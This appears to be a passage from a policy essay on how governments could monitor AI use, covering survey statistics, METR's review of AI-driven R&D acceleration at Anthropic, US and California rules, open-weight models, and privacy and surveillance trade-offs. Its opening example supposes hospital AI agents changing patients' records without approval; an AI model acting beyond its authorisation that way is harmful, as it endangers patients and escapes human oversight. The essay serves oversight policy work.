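Fast data can still be too thin. Suppose a health regulator asks 300 hospitals every quarter whether they let an agent change patients' records without approval, and the share rises from 2% to 4%. The standard error of the change, which indicates how far chance alone would typically move it, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 300 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 300) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

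The two-point rise, from six hospitals to twelve, is only 1.4 times the standard error. Statisticians usually want a rise of at least about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change this large, up or down, about one time in seven. The practice may really have doubled, but the regulator could not tell from these answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, it would need about 1,140 answers in each round.

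The British survey of financial firms has the same difficulty. Only 105 firms answered it in full, so the 2% that had given agents broad autonomy were about two firms. The Bank of England can question both directly, which is more useful than a significance test. A regulator that questions every institution it oversees has no sampling error, although some institutions may not answer or may answer wrongly.

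Usage records are much better at revealing rare uses. If a type of request rises from 20 to 40 between two samples of a million conversations each, the increase is about 2.6 times its standard error, even though 40 is only one conversation in 25,000. This assumes that the conversations are independent. If one person sent half of the 40, the increase would mean much less, so the company should count accounts as well as conversations.

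Searching many places at once creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Suppose an agency divides its data into 20 sectors in each of 50 states and tests each of the 1,000 cells for a change at the usual 5% level. If nothing has changed anywhere, about 50 cells will still trigger an alarm in every round. If ten cells have a real problem and the test detects eight of them, the agency will get almost 60 alarms, and only about one in seven will be real.

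The agency could test the flagged cells again with fresh data. Two or three of the false alarms would be flagged again, along with about six of the eight real problems. Investigators could manage a list that short, but the agency would have to wait for the new data and would miss one or two real problems. The agency could also limit testing to hospitals, banks and power companies in each state, which would reduce the expected number of false alarms from 50 to seven or eight.

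Surveys could hardly support the full search. The agency would need 1,140 answers in each of 1,000 cells, or 1.14 million per round. The Census Bureau receives about 20,000 every two weeks, which would be about 20 per cell. A survey can follow a few large sectors closely, but a search across the whole economy would have to rely on records that companies already keep.

### Use inside AI companies

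Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic's internal AI use. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

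METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement, 1.9 times as fast, came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because a company can also speed up by buying more computing power or hiring more people.

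The study also shows how a company's public account can differ from its private one. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The two versions do not contradict each other, but a government official who read only the public one would have thought the company was further from a twofold speedup.

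Anthropic had set a threshold in advance to give early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that July date, which is about how long the time horizon takes to double.

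Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from a government that can protect secrets.

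METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to it. Governments have much less by right.

### What current US rules provide

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 combines measures on cybersecurity and cybercrime with a voluntary framework for frontier models (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Companies would give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

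A government could use those 30 days to find a dangerous capability before the public has access to it, but it would not learn who uses the model after release or for what. The 30 days would also do little about internal use, because a company can work with a model for months before it is ready for release.

The framework may require more, but outsiders cannot tell because the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for the details of a test, since a developer might otherwise train its model to pass it, but is harder to justify for the list of information companies must provide.

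California's SB 53 is the more useful of the two for monitoring internal use. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The law does not require figures on agents' working hours, computing power or human review. The two versions of Anthropic's August report suggest that even an accurate summary can leave out a lot.

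SB 53 requires a developer to publish information about each new frontier model when deploying it, including its intended uses. The developer does not have to disclose how many users the model has, which sectors they work in or what they do with it. A health regulator would therefore not learn through either the order or SB 53 that fifty hospital groups share a triage model.

### Models that anyone can run

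Most of the signals described so far depend on a company that can see how people use a model, and open-weight models may have no such company. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The parameters of the leading open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer has published them, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall them or find out what people do with them.

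In late 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. This delay is useful for early warning because usage records from closed models can show what people will soon be able to do unobserved with open ones. If the gap is six months, a dangerous use that appears in a closed model in late 2026 could be possible with an open one by mid-2027. But if the gap is three months and the government's data are 91 days old, the government will learn of the use at about the time people can switch to open models, where it can't observe them.

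Cloud companies can fill part of the gap, because many organisations run open-weight models on rented servers. Stein and colleagues point out that when a cloud company offers such a model as a service, it acts as the host and still processes the data. A government could ask cloud companies how much each sector uses each open model. But if a customer rents bare servers and installs the model itself, the customer is the host, and the cloud company may see only that its chips are in use.

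Download counts are quick to obtain and often public, but they are a poor measure of use. A hospital group could download a model once for 10,000 staff, while an automated test at a software firm could download the same model every night and never use it for real work. People can also share copies directly, and the original site's count doesn't include these. It is still reasonable to ask more questions when downloads rise suddenly.

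Surveys could cover organisations that run models on their own machines. The Census Bureau could ask firms whether they do this, and a health regulator could ask hospitals which model they use, though respondents may not know.

None of these methods would find a criminal group running an open-weight model on its own server. A government may therefore have to prepare for this kind of misuse without waiting for evidence that it is happening. For example, if closed models become able to find flaws in hospital software, hospitals have until open models can do the same to fix those flaws.

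### A legal channel outside the statistical office

Suppose a statistical office learns from its survey that most hospitals with AI triage use the same model, and that several have reported the same fault. Statistical confidentiality forbids the office to tell the health regulator which hospitals reported it. The office may also be unable to name the model, if that would reveal what an individual supplier had reported.

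Governments should not weaken this rule to help monitoring. Firms answer questions about revenue, layoffs and failures partly because the answers cannot be used against them. If hospitals learned that a survey answer could lead to an inspection, some would stop replying and others would stop admitting faults. The regulator might identify a few hospitals this way, but the government would no longer have a reliable picture of the whole country.

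The regulator needs its own legal power to collect information because it never sees the answers to the statistical office's survey. It could use the office's published totals to decide what to ask. For example, if the office reports that 70% of the hospitals with AI triage depend on one model, the regulator could require every hospital with an emergency department to name its triage product, and require the suppliers to name the models behind those products.

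In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 allows the Office for National Statistics to make businesses answer surveys, which Stein and colleagues consider a useful model for requests about AI. Compulsion would help with the low response rate of the US survey. The office also regularly receives aggregated data from payment companies. Each AI host could similarly send weekly totals of use by sector, which would be faster than any questionnaire and would spare most businesses the work of answering one.

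Both arrangements are used to produce statistics. The Financial Conduct Authority is a better precedent for a regulator's channel, because it monitors how reliably payment companies keep their services running, knows which company has failed, and can act against it. The EU's Digital Services Act limits the burden by applying some duties only to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. A similar size threshold would work well for general chatbots but poorly for triage tools, because a small supplier can still serve every hospital in a city.

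A government could also begin without a new law. The US and British AI institutes already have voluntary agreements to test models before release, and Stein and colleagues suggest extending these to cover usage data. Companies with good records are more likely to agree, however, which would bias the data. Compulsory requests avoid that bias, but only if officials know enough about the industry to ask for the right data.

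### Privacy, secrecy, cost and surveillance

The privacy objection is much stronger for some requests than for others. A host's downtime or total volume by sector reveals nothing about any individual. Chat logs can include details of illnesses, debts and family quarrels, and removing names may not be enough to make them anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user, even if the agent's identifier does not. A government can avoid most of this risk by sending its question to the company and receiving only totals. But totals that protect individuals also hide rare uses, so this method is good for detecting common problems, such as bad advice about industrial chemicals, but not a handful of people seeking a weapon.

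Companies also worry that competitors could use figures on AI use by sector to decide where to sell next. Stein and colleagues reply that publishing some figures might encourage useful competition, and that full confidentiality is risky because commercial interests came into conflict with public safety in other industries where regulators promised it. It would be sensible to give the regulator detailed figures at once and the public broader ones later. The regulator would also need the right to publish a warning when people are in danger, even if it had promised to protect trade secrets.

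Cost is a stronger objection to some of these measures than to others. METR's study of Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, not counting Anthropic's own staff time. A government that repeated it twice a year at five companies would need five or six specialists. It might struggle to hire them, since Rao and colleagues list recruiting qualified people among the barriers to monitoring. A register of every AI product in every hospital would cost far more, mostly because of the hospital staff time it would take. If companies paid for the monitoring, the public would save money, but Stein and colleagues cite drug safety research as evidence that industry-funded monitoring can be of poor quality.

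The surveillance objection is the hardest to answer. A system that can count how many people ask about explosives can also count how many ask about abortion, asylum or organising a protest, and a later government might want to know who they are. AI companies already search conversations for misuse, so the technical ability exists whatever the government does. Giving a government the legal right to ask companies for this data calls for caution, because the state could then use it to punish people.

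The law could reduce the danger by listing the topics the government may ask about, requiring it to publish every question, allowing only totals to leave the company, and having a court decide any request for a name. These limits would slow an urgent inquiry, and a determined government could repeal them. They would be needed mainly for the search for dangerous new uses, which depends on what people type. A government can find out how many hospitals share a model, how often agents act without approval, or how much an AI company relies on its own agents by questioning organisations, without reading anyone's conversations.
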